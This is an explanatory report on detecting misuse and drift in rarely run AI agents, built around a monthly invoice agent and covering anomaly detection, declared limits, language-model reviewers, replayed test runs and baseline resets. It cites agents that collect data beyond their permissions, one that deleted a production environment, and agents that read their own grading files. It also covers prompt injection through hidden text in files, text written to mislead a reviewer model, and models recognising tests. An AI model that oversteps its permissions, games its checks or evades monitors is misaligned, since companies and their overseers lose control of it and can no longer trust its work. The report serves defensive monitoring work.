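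An AI security engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) had found that handwritten signatures of known threats worked better than anomaly detection. The engineer, one of 14 experts interviewed about detecting AI systems that escape human control, had worked in detection and said of years of attempts to flag anomalous server and browser behaviour automatically that "we never really succeeded at that". This is one person's experience, and it supports declared limits only indirectly, because signatures describe what attackers do, whereas declared limits describe what the agent may do. The three experts asked about behavioural signs of a rogue AI converged on anomaly detection as the most practical method, and one considered it the best available approach to threats nobody has seen before.

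### Checking whether the agent did its job properly

AgentSpy also looks at obligations, including whether an agent uses the guidance its developers supply and works consistently from one run to the next. To measure consistency, it counts the commands, files and servers in each run and converts the counts into proportions. If p_a(r) is the share of resource r in run a, the similarity of runs a and b is

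Σ min(p_a(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(p_a(r), p_b(r))

The tool calculates this separately for commands, files and servers and averages the three results. A score of 1 means both runs used the same resources in the same proportions, and 0 means they used none of the same resources.

Bühler and colleagues had three language models attempt 77 tasks three times each. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more similar to each other than a set that included runs of another task. This was a fairly easy test, because the other task was always the one whose guidance differed most. For one model, average similarity was 0.60 for runs of the same task and 0.30 for mixed sets. Normal repeats of a task can differ a lot, so a low similarity score alone is weak evidence of misuse.

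People learned more from the reports by reading them. Two of the researchers examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. In 16 of them (18%), at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, most often contact with an irrelevant online service. In six (7%), the agent had read the files used to grade it. In 15 (17%), it had reached the result without the developers' guidance. For example, one agent was asked to find fabricated references in a bibliography. After the prescribed lookups failed, it found the right entries because their identifiers looked odd. If the invoice agent took the same shortcut, it could produce correct reports for years and then approve a forged invoice with a plausible number.

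### Rules derived from past runs

Writing rules by hand takes effort and leaves gaps, so Liu and colleagues designed TraceAegis to derive them from past runs. It first gives each tool a level according to how early it appears, then splits each run into short sequences. In the hospital example, a run that sends a patient to two departments becomes two sequences, one per department. A language model then writes the conditions for each sequence, such as knee pain for a referral to orthopaedics, and merges similar cases into a general rule. A new run passes if its sequences have occurred before and their conditions match.

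Splitting the runs makes better use of the history, because the detector can learn about orthopaedics from any run that reaches that department, whatever else the patient needed. In the hospital scenario, leaving this step out raised the false-alarm rate from 8% to 74% with one language model and from 3% to 49% with another. (These rates follow from the precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report.)

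Even so, TraceAegis depends on history as much as any statistical baseline does. Judging by the reported scores, about 300 of the 1,300 benign traces in each scenario were test cases. That leaves up to 1,000 to learn from, which the invoice agent would take 83 years to produce. A simpler agent would presumably need fewer, but 12 runs may not include a credit note or a disputed invoice. The detector also never discards a learned relationship between tools, so it would keep accepting the sequence of steps from any compromised run among the 12, as well as sequences the company has since abandoned.

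A written rule about the order of steps avoids this dependence. In a simulated attack, hidden text in a file made a technology company's agent for finding software security flaws write its report before verifying the findings. TraceAegis flagged 132 of the 140 runs with tampered sequences in that exercise. But the agent followed a standard five-stage workflow, so its owner could have written "verify before reporting" on the first day. For the invoice agent, a few such rules may cover most of what matters.

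### A language model as reviewer

Some limits are hard to express as fixed rules. For example, the owner may want to let the invoice agent write to a supplier only about a mismatched invoice. For such cases, Google Cloud lets administrators write policies in ordinary language. Its system compares each proposed tool call with the policies and the user's intent, and blocks any call that conflicts with either.

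A language model can also review a run afterwards. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a three-layer system that was in private preview in September 2026. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A language model then reads those sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation. The third layer examines individual tool calls. In the inventory example, the system reports a 95% probability of resource exhaustion and suggests limiting how often the user can call the tool.

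The reviewing model reads only what the first layer, a statistical filter, selects. If the filter compares each session with the agent's earlier ones, it has very little data for an agent that runs monthly. A run with one unauthorised email and an ordinary number of tool calls might never reach the reviewer. But the filter exists partly to save money, and reading 12 runs a year is cheap. A team that builds its own reviewer for rarely run agents can leave the filter out and have the model read every run.

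The reviewer will still make mistakes, and its false-alarm rate may not be low. Liu and colleagues gave the hospital runs to five language models, both on their own and as part of TraceAegis. The table shows the resulting rates.

| Language model | Detection rate, model alone | False-alarm rate, model alone | Detection rate, TraceAegis | False-alarm rate, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 52% | 93% | 36% |
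| GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 2% | 97% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% | 16% | 94% | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82% | 12% | 97% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 5% | 96% | 3% |

For an agent that runs monthly, a false-alarm rate of 2% means one false alarm in about four years, and 52% means six a year. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. But the results also varied with the agent under review, so a team can't simply adopt a rate measured on a different agent. GPT-OSS-120B on its own detected 78% of abnormal runs at the hospital and 49% in a company's purchasing department, where it caught only 13 of 150 runs in which the agent followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content.

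Google plans to let customers define their own anomalies and test the definitions on past traffic. The invoice agent has only 12 past runs to test on. If the reviewer flags none of them, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%. A company with 200 agents that each run monthly could test the reviewer on one run from each, and zero false alarms in those 200 runs would put the upper bound at 1.5%. That figure is an average over the fleet, so the rate for the invoice agent could be higher.

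An attacker can also write text aimed at the reviewer. Bühler and colleagues point out that text in a tool's output can mislead a model that reads it as part of the run. The invoice containing the instruction to email supplier records could also include a claim that the finance director has approved the email. That claim would not affect a fixed rule on destinations.

### Misuse within the limits

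Limits usually allow more than the agent does in practice. The invoice agent reads about 400 records a month, but its database permission may cover every supplier the company has ever had. If it is allowed to email suppliers, it can also send one of them a competitor's prices. Bollinger and colleagues write that an AI system that misbehaves inside an organisation already has legitimate access, so it needs no break-in that could trigger an alarm. They cite a December 2025 incident in which an AWS coding agent, assigned a routine fix, deleted and rebuilt a production environment and caused a 13-hour outage.

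Tighter limits catch more misuse, but they also catch agents that overstep for harmless reasons. Cao and colleagues gave 13 language models tasks that each had a permitted solution and a tempting shortcut outside the limits. When asked to draft a follow-up email, for instance, an agent could use the contact details it had been given or search a manager's mailbox for more. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting data they had no permission to use, although nobody was attacking them. In 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping. Because the tasks were designed to tempt the agents, rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. An alert about such a run is correct, since the agent did break its limits, but a team looking for attackers may treat it as another false alarm.

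Limits also go out of date. If the company moves its invoices to a new server and nobody updates the list of allowed destinations, the next run will breach the list even though nothing is wrong. An hourly agent would reveal the outdated list the same day, but a quarterly agent might reveal it three months later, when the person who made the change has forgotten about it. A rule for year-end work may go untested for up to a year. Permissions the agent no longer needs are harder to notice because they never cause an alert.

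Supporters of declared limits can reply that rarely run agents are often the easiest to specify. An agent that reconciles invoices once a month has one task, a few tools and a short list of destinations, and its owner can review the list before each run. If writing the limits takes two hours per agent, 200 agents take 400 hours, as much time as the same company would lose to ten months of false alarms at a rate of 5%. Reviewers could also look up what the agent was supposed to do instead of having to work it out.

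This reply is persuasive for agents with a fixed routine, but an agent that runs rarely may still have a broad task. An agent that closes the books each quarter may need access to every account and have to deal with whatever went wrong in the previous three months. Its owner may not know in advance what access it needs. The owner could learn this from test runs, but would probably still have to grant broad permissions. Misuse within those permissions would then look like permitted work.

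## Adding evidence with test runs

An agent that closes a company's books every quarter has a short history because it runs only four times a year. The company can also run it on copies of old data. In a test run, a team runs the agent to observe it, usually on known inputs and without real effects.

Test runs address the shortage of evidence more directly than the other approaches. Waiting takes years, peers may behave differently, and declared limits depend on someone anticipating what will matter, but a team can do test runs whenever it likes. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes tests of customer-service agents, a batch of 100 simulated runs took less than ten minutes. The invoice agent needs more than eight years to complete 100 real runs. The team can also test inputs it would never want in production, such as an invoice with hidden instructions.

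### Replaying old inputs

To learn how much the agent's behaviour varies when its input stays the same, the team can restore the invoices and supplier records from, say, last March and run the agent on them ten times in isolation. Any differences between the runs then come from the agent.

A language-model agent, unlike a fixed script, can behave differently from one run to the next even with settings meant to remove randomness. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that other customers' requests in the same batch slightly affect a hosted model's calculations, and that successive requests may go to different hardware. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that repeated runs of one test can differ in their tool calls as well as their final output.

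Software that offers "replay" often repeats a recorded run instead of producing a new one. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records every point at which an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses a route. Its full replay returns the recorded output at each of these points. It reproduced six recorded runs identically 20 times each without calling a model, which is useful for debugging but adds no evidence about how the agent's behaviour varies. To measure variation, the model has to run live while the tools return recorded or simulated results. *NovaFabric* (2026), the documentation of another recorder, warns that running a prompt again next month is "a new experiment", which is what a team needs for measuring variation.

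Recorded tool results cover only the calls the agent originally made, so if it looks up one more supplier than it did in March, the record has no answer. A copy of the March database solves this problem for the invoice agent. Where no such copy exists, a second language model can simulate the tool's answers. In *SynthTools* (2025), a simulator of this kind matched the real tool in 151 of 161 calls, and all ten mismatches came from six of the 20 tools.

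Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI tested simulated tools on a larger scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 120,000 runs of a coding agent. They showed a language model a real and a simulated ending of the same run and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the model wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only network services.

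### Why ten replays are not ten months

Suppose the team replays each of the invoice agent's 12 months ten times, and the record counts within each month have a standard deviation of 5. That is a variance of 25, compared with 400 for the real runs. The other 375 comes from differences between months, such as new suppliers or a busy season.

The 120 test runs are therefore worth far fewer than 120 real ones. If n measurements each have variance v and any two of them have correlation ρ, their sum contains n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of ρv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average, (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Independent measurements would give v/n, so the n correlated ones are worth only

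n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size.

For replays of the same month, the correlation ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the month, here 375/400 or 0.94. Ten replays are then worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.94), or 1.06 runs, and all 120 are worth fewer than 13. Replays add much more evidence about features that depend mainly on the agent's own choices, such as how often it rephrases a failed query. If ρ is 0.1, ten replays are worth 5.3 runs and 120 are worth 63. A team can estimate ρ from a small batch of replays before running more.

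The formula also shows why recording more events per run is no substitute for more runs. Suppose the agent makes 400 database queries per run and the team records how long each one takes. If a slow server tends to slow all the queries in a run, their times might have a correlation of 0.1. The 400 times are then equivalent to 400 / (1 + 399 × 0.1), or about 9.8, independent measurements. Recording 4,000 queries per run would raise this only to 9.98, and no number of queries could raise it above 1/ρ, which is 10 here. Over 12 runs, 4,800 query times are equivalent to about 117 independent measurements.

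Even these 117 help only with questions about query times. For questions about emails, only the number of runs counts. The same rule appears in the *agentnorm* documentation as "the unit is a run, not a span", where a span is a single recorded step. Detailed logs still help whoever has to explain an alert.

### Running the same inputs before every real run

Test runs can also show whether the agent itself has changed since its last real run. The team chooses a fixed set of inputs, runs the agent on them once, and stores the results. Before each real run, the team runs the agent on the same inputs again and compares the new results with the stored ones. A systematic difference suggests that somebody has changed the model, the prompt or a tool.

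Such changes are common enough to matter to an agent that runs rarely. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 mostly cheap endpoints (addresses at which providers serve language models) for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight of them. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had redirected requests to a different model. So 15% of these endpoints apparently changed in less time than passes between the invoice agent's runs. In the 2025 study of log probabilities, endpoints at the provider Fireworks had an average of 2.2 suspected changes a year. If changes came at random at that rate, a quarterly agent would have a 42% chance of at least one change between runs.

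The statistical method for this comparison comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. They asked whether companies that host open models serve the same model that its developer released, and noted that users could also compare a service with its own earlier answers. Their test collects answers to the same prompts from both sources and measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they match. It then calculates

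D = (average similarity within source A) + (average similarity within source B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If both sources use the same model, answers from different sources should be as similar as answers from the same source, and D should be close to zero. To get a p-value, the user can shuffle the answers between the sources many times and count how often D is at least as large as the original value.

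In simulations with 25 prompts, an average of ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed and watermarked versions of models. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven served something different from the released model, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The test also detected models that had been further trained on code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. This suggests that a team's fixed inputs don't have to resemble the material that caused the change.

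### How many inputs are enough

Running a whole agent costs more than asking a model for 50 words, so a team may want only one result per input. *agentnorm* offers a paired permutation test for this case. If nothing has changed, each input's old and new results were equally likely to come in either order. The test measures the overall difference between old and new results, then recalculates it for every possible choice of which inputs have their two results swapped.

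With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which pairs to swap. Swapping every pair only exchanges the labels "old" and "new", which leaves the difference the same, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ distinct arrangements. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which occurs when the real arrangement has the largest difference. With five inputs this is 1/16, or 6.25%, so a test at the 5% level can never detect a change. The minimum falls to 3.1% with six inputs and 0.2% with ten, a level that a conformal p-value could reach only with 511 past runs. However, the test can show only that the agent now treats these ten inputs differently, not that the agent's 13th real run was abnormal.

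*agentnorm*'s developer tried the test on stored answers to about 100 questions, drawing 500 random subsets of each size. The models were Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku and Amazon's Nova. The table shows how often the test reported a difference at the 5% level.

| Comparison | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Nova Pro | 0% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
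| Haiku 4.5 and Nova Lite | 0% | 46.6% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Nova Lite and Nova Pro, with different retrieval | 0% | 24.4% | 59.0% | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 with two retrieval pipelines | 0% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Ten inputs were enough to tell two very different models apart, but similar models required 20 to 50. A silent update to a model is probably a smaller change than any of these swaps. The zeros in the five-input column follow from the arithmetic of the paired test. An unpaired version, which ignores whether answers belong to the same question, detected the difference between Sonnet and Nova Pro 45% of the time with five inputs, but it was weaker than the paired test with ten or more.

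The last row shows a more serious weakness. The test almost never detected a change when the developer kept the model but changed the retrieval pipeline, the software that selects documents for the model to read before it answers. This is because the test compares the length of the answers and their three-character sequences, which reflect a model's writing style more than the content of its answers. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be a change in which supplier records it reads. A team should compare tool calls, record counts and destinations as well as text. It should also let read-only tools run live, since a test that uses stored tool results can't detect a change in the tool.

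Asking each question many times avoids the minimum p-value without adding inputs. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five simple questions, such as choosing a number from a list, and ask each about 50 times. The 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, so the invoice agent's owner could test before every run for less than 60 cents a year. Spreading requests over several questions is worthwhile because, in the 2026 study of endpoints, five prompts with ten answers each detected changes better than one prompt with 50.

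These tests can raise an alarm even when the model hasn't changed, because different settings or hidden instructions also alter the answers. Miao and colleagues point out that the test can't show whether the model, the settings or the instructions changed. If the team sends its questions straight to the model, the test also won't cover the agent's own prompt and tools. A team could sensibly run the cheap model test every month, along with 10 or 20 full test runs of the agent.

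### What old inputs and copied tools leave out

Replaying March shows how the agent handles March, but not what it will do with its first credit note or the year-end invoices. If the contents of the invoices determine whether the agent sends an email, as they would with a hidden instruction, five replays of each of the 12 months add almost no evidence to the 12 original runs. The upper bound on the email rate in new months therefore stays near 22%.

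Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the code of tools that block unsafe actions, then tested each changed tool against the recorded input of one past incident. No test based on those recordings could have detected 110 of the changes, because the input never reached the altered code or the tool still made the same decision. A fixed set of inputs will miss many changes of this kind unless the team includes unusual cases.

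Test conditions can also differ from production in ways that nobody notices. Williams and colleagues replayed past conversations with a new model to predict how often it would misbehave after release. Their worst prediction was for how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but there were 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the test and production systems. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was an ordinary difference in how they generated the responses, and they have since fixed it.

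A language model may also recognise that it is in a test. In the same study, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but this result is a reason to test with real past inputs rather than invented ones. Deliberate evasion is harder to rule out. Miao and colleagues note that a dishonest intermediary could recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

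Cost is a smaller obstacle. *ARIA* (Azevedo, Lima and Faria, 2026) used language-model agents to test a car's infotainment system, and six test scenarios cost an estimated $8.28 with one model and $28.56 with a stronger one. At those prices, 60 test runs would cost between $83 and $286 per agent. Even $286 compares well with the cost of four hours spent investigating a single false alarm. These agents sent a screenshot to the model at every step, so an agent that reads text should be cheaper to test. *AgentAssay* (2026) claims that stable agents need four to seven times fewer trials when the number of trials is adjusted to an agent's variability.

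Building tools that have no real effects is probably the larger part of the work. The team needs an email service that records messages without sending them and a database that can be restored after each run. It then has to keep these copies consistent with the real systems. *Screen Before You Serve* reports that most of the engineering effort went into this kind of integration, and that the real back-end systems' behaviour, delays and side effects remained untested.

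Once such an environment exists, the team can also use it for new inputs. The team could rehearse the invoice agent's 13th run on a copy of that month's data and see the attempted email before any supplier records left the company. If the email recurred in nine of ten rehearsals but never in replays of earlier months, something in the new data would probably be the cause. The team could then trace the email to a single record in about nine rounds by removing half of the remaining records each time.

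## Whether the comparison runs resemble the run being judged

A test run, a peer's run or the agent's own run from last March is useful evidence only if it resembles the run being judged. People who rely on an agent's own record doubt that its peers do the same work, while those who prefer peers or test runs object that last year's runs came from different software. Checking a run against declared limits requires no other runs, so it avoids this dispute.

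The conformal p-value of 1/13 for the invoice agent's 13th run is valid only if the runs are exchangeable, and even a slow trend would violate that condition. Suppose the company gains suppliers steadily, so the agent reads five more records each month, and the counts vary around that trend with a standard deviation of 9. The first 12 counts would still have a standard deviation of about 20, but a normal 13th run would be the highest so far more than half the time.

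An agent can also influence its own later runs. Mehta (2026) points out in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* that runs stop being exchangeable when they share something that earlier runs can modify, such as a database. If the invoice agent carries unmatched invoices over to the next month, one bad month raises the next month's count.

### How much identical runs differ

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how much language-model agents vary when nothing around them changes. The study tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the differences came from the models.

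Tool-sequence similarity compares the order of tool calls in two runs. It counts the calls one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. The average was 0.87, so two runs of the same task differed in roughly one call out of eight. Argument consistency compares the inputs to those calls, such as search terms and dates, and averaged 0.69. On deliberately vague requests, the two averages fell to 0.79 and 0.52. The invoice agent's task is more specific, so its runs should be more alike than these.

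Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it had no clear relationship with whether the agent completed its task. But the recipient of an email is also an argument, so a security team can't dismiss all such variation. The monitor should ignore changes in how the agent words a search, but not changes in where it sends data. Yagubyan also suggests checking only the first two tool calls, where 60% of the differences began. That would miss an instruction hidden in an invoice, which has no effect until the agent reads the invoice.

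An earlier study by Mehta, which Yagubyan cites, found that agents answering the same question repeatedly produced 2.0 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs. In the study's current version, Mehta reports averages of 2.3 to 4.2 for four models over 8,000 runs. Turning down the models' randomness reduces this variation but doesn't always eliminate it. At the lowest setting, two of the models repeated essentially the same sequence in all five runs of a question, while Llama 3.1 still averaged 2.3 sequences.

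With this much variation, 12 runs are too few to give a reliable list of an agent's normal sequences. Suppose the invoice agent follows its usual sequence in 70% of runs and each of six harmless variants in 5%. Ten runs would then contain 3.4 distinct sequences on average, which is within Mehta's range. The 13th run would have a 16% chance (0.3 × 0.95¹²) of following a variant missing from the first 12, so a rule that flags unfamiliar sequences would flag almost one normal run in six. With only three such variants, and the usual sequence in 85% of runs, it would flag 8%.

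These figures are probably too low for the invoice agent, because its invoices change every month and the agents in both studies received identical inputs. A few hundred runs of real monthly agents, with every tool call recorded, would show how much changing inputs raise the figures. Until then, a similarity score is safer than an exact match, because a run that swaps two steps still scores close to the usual sequence.

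### Peers and test runs that only look similar

Two agents with the same task and instructions can behave very differently if they use different models. Mehta gave the four models the same instructions for 50 tasks that involved fixing software faults, with a command line as their only tool. GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 81.8. On the question-answering tasks, which allowed only three tools, every model averaged between 4.2 and 5.4 steps. A copy of the invoice agent that runs on another model is therefore a poor guide to how many steps a run should take, especially if the agents can choose their steps freely.

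Test runs have a similar weakness when they simulate a person. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that talked to simulated customers. One detector scored each run by how far its text was from that of successful runs. When GPT-4o wrote the customer's messages, the detector ranked a failed run above a successful one about 80% of the time. When a different model played the customer, this fell to 55%, barely better than guessing, although the agent had not changed. A simulated supplier could distort a baseline for the invoice agent's emails in the same way.

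A team can check for such distortions with runs it already has. If it replays each of the 12 past months ten times, and the test environment is faithful, the real run should have a higher record count than all ten replays in about one month out of 11. If this happens in five of the 12 months, which would have a probability of about 0.3% in a faithful environment, the test runs are not comparable on that feature.

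### Why a new version needs a new baseline

Liu and colleagues write an agent's next action as π(h_t, G, T). Replacing the model changes π, editing the prompt usually changes the objective G, and adding a tool changes the tool set T. After any of these changes, the agent may act differently on the same invoice, so its old runs no longer show what it would normally do.

*agentnorm* keeps a separate baseline for each version of an agent and starts a new one at each deployment. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure for new model versions, in which a company suspends the agent, discards its baseline and stored runs, and lets it return only after a validation round has produced a new baseline. Comparing the agent with its old baseline could cause false alarms, or leave people believing that the monitor still works when it doesn't.

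Some behaviours change more than others. In a small manual test of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that their database and login functions stayed stable, while tasks that required structured data often broke. One model also wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python. One database function passed every test, then failed one the next day under the same model name. The paper takes this as a sign of a silent change, but ordinary variation could also explain it.

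Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first running a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to see how large a difference chance alone produces. He cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over time in which the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

Changing an agent's settings can affect its behaviour as much as changing its model. Kaplan trained a reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful, then tested it on unrelated questions about its own interests and harmful requests. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If someone shortens the invoice agent's reasoning to save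 money, its owner should treat the result as a new version.

An agent that runs monthly and changes quarterly never has more than three comparable runs, including the one the team is judging. The third run of a version has only two earlier runs to compare it with, so its conformal p-value can't be lower than 1/3. If neither of those runs sent an email, the agent might still normally send one in as many as 78% of runs.

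### Resetting, discounting, or keeping some features

Resetting the baseline with each new version of the agent avoids misleading comparisons, but the monitor then never has enough runs to detect anything subtle. It also misses faults introduced by the new version, because they become part of the new baseline.

Discounting keeps the old runs but gives them less weight. The right weight depends on how far a new version typically moves the agent's mean. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the standard deviation of these shifts, n old runs tell the team as much about the new mean as

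σ² / (σ²/n + δ²)

new runs would. The table applies this to the invoice agent's 12 runs, with σ at 20 records.

| Typical shift between versions (δ) | New runs that 12 old runs are worth |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| 5 records | 6.9 |
| 10 records | 3.0 |
| 20 records | 0.9 |
| 40 records | 0.2 |

Bourazas and colleagues' charts typically give all the old runs together the weight of one new run. That weight would be right here if δ were about 19 records. A team can't estimate δ from one agent that has changed once or twice, but it could from published logs of many rarely run agents if each change of model, prompt and tool were marked. A company with 200 agents could also estimate δ from its own logs if it recorded the version with every run.

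The third option is to keep the old baseline only for features that the change is unlikely to affect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates how often an agent takes each action from the order of the actions and from the time and money it uses. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) adds a measure based only on which types of action appear in a run. Suppose the old version of the invoice agent queries the database, matches invoices and writes a report, while the new version queries the database twice before doing the rest. The sequence, number and proportions of the calls have changed, but the set of tools is the same. The monitor can keep its list of familiar tools and build a new baseline for the number of calls.

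Running stored inputs through both versions shows which features survive. *RADE* (2026) gives a simple statistic for this,

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

where g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces for input x, such as answering or asking a person for help. D is the share of inputs for which the outcome differs between versions. For the invoice agent, g could be the set of tools in a run. If none of 20 stored inputs gave a different set, D could still be as high as 14%, so the evidence is useful but far from conclusive. The team should also run the old version twice, as in Kaplan's null test, to find out how often g differs without any change. *RADE* warns that D misses changes within an outcome. An agent that used to email the finance director and now emails a stranger still uses the same tools.

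Keeping selected features is the best option for most agents that change every few months. Tools and destinations often stay the same when the model changes. Record counts may too, if they depend mainly on how many invoices arrive. Timing and the number of steps will probably change, so the team should reset those.

### Rolling windows

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends keeping up with change by calculating the baseline from a moving window of recent activity, because a baseline fixed at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal. It suggests weekly windows for agents under active development and windows of a month or longer for stable ones.

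For the invoice agent, a weekly window is empty about three weeks out of four, and a monthly window contains a single run. A 12-month window has enough runs to be useful but mixes versions for a year after every change. Suppose a new version raises the agent's average from 400 records to 440. Six months later, the window holds equal numbers of runs from each version. The average is 420 and the standard deviation is about 29. The limits have widened from 320 and 480 to about 304 and 536, which fit neither version well.

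AWS also advises teams to show anomalies alongside configuration and model changes. For a monthly agent, this is more useful than the window because the team can divide the history where a change is marked. AWS recommends taking the first baseline from a "representative observation period". For an agent whose work depends on the calendar, that period is at least a year.

### Year-end and other calendar effects

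Suppose the invoice agent's 13th run closes the financial year. Its first run closed the previous year, and the 11 runs in between covered ordinary months. If year-end runs differ from ordinary ones, the first run is the only comparable one in the agent's history.

A standard deviation can't be calculated from a single comparison run, and the lowest possible conformal p-value is 1/2. Even if the agent sent no email in that run, it could still normally send emails in up to 95% of year-end runs, perhaps to ask suppliers for annual statements.

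The team can do better if it assumes that year-end raises the average but leaves the spread unchanged. Say the first run read 435 records. For all 12 runs to have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 20, the other 11 must average 397, with a standard deviation of 17.5. The limits for another year-end run are then

435 ± 3.96 × 17.5 × √2

or about 337 and 533, so the 470 records look unremarkable. (The multiplier is 3.96 because only 11 runs determine the spread, and √2 appears because the estimated mean comes from a single run.) The team has no way to check from this history that year-end runs vary as little as ordinary ones.

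The 100 subsidiaries' copies completed 100 year-end runs last year. If the subsidiaries close their books in the same way, those runs would show how much the record count usually rises at year-end. For agents without such copies, several years of dated, published logs would show which kinds of task have a real year-end effect. The team can also divide the record count by the number of invoices in the accounting system, because a busy month raises both.

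If an agent runs once a quarter and every quarter is different, each run has only one comparable run among the previous four, the one from the same quarter a year earlier.

### One bad run in the history

A history may also include a run in which someone misused the agent unnoticed. Suppose the invoice agent read an average of 400 records in 11 of its 12 runs, with a standard deviation of 20, and read 600 in the twelfth because someone was copying supplier data. Including that run raises the average to 417 and the standard deviation to 61. The limits for the next run are then about 173 and 660, so a second theft of the same size would pass. With only the 11 good runs, the limits would be 317 and 483.

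A bad run in the history also distorts ranks. If a new run reads 600 records too, it ties with the earlier theft, and its p-value is 2/13, or 15%. If the bad run sent an email, a rule that flags first-time actions will never flag an email again. With so few runs, *agentnorm* uses the highest past score as its threshold, so the bad run alone may determine it.

The team can't find the bad run by comparing all 12 with their joint average. The correct threshold for 12 runs is 3.85 standard deviations, but no value among 12 can lie more than 3.2 standard deviations from an average that includes it. Comparing each run with the other 11 works much better and takes almost no effort. The run that read 600 records lies ten standard deviations above the average of the others. But if two of the 12 runs read 600 records, this check misses both, because each is then less than three standard deviations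 above the average of the other 11.

Robust estimates can tolerate several bad runs. The team replaces the average with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.48 times the median distance from the median. One run with 600 records barely changes either estimate. However, a spread estimated this way from 12 good runs is about as uncertain as an ordinary standard deviation from five. Allowing for that uncertainty gives limits of roughly 260 and 540, which would catch another theft of 600 records but are much wider than the limits of 320 and 480 for a clean history.

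Robust methods also give little weight to legitimate but rare runs. If the one high count came from last year's closing, ignoring it makes a false alarm at the next closing more likely.

Naagarajan and Streif report a more hopeful result for detectors that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before each action. Their detector measures how far these are from the activations in successful runs. It remained useful when about 30% of the reference runs were unmarked failures, and its calibration stayed stable with as few as five reference runs. However, customers of a hosted model usually can't see its activations, and the reference stopped working when the agent changed. In most of the failures in the study's main collection, the agent also gave up early, which may be easier to detect than a theft by an agent that otherwise does its job. If incident reports included the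 number of runs between a compromise and its discovery, they would show how often unmarked failures get into teams' reference runs.

### When the monitor itself changes

If a language model reviews the invoice agent's runs, the model's verdicts can change even when the agent hasn't. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment repeated with the same dated version of GPT-4o as evaluator. The effect under study appeared in all eight runs in May and in none of the eight in June. The paper attributes the change to a silent update, but this is a single case and the provider had not confirmed an update.

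*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes how to tell whether the system or its judge has changed. The team collects a fixed set of examples that people have already scored, called anchors, and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. A change in the monitored system can't affect these old examples, so if the judge's scores move away from the human ones, the judge has changed. A betting test, like the one for record counts, adds up this evidence. If the test on the anchors raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set waiting period afterwards, the method attributes the change to the judge.

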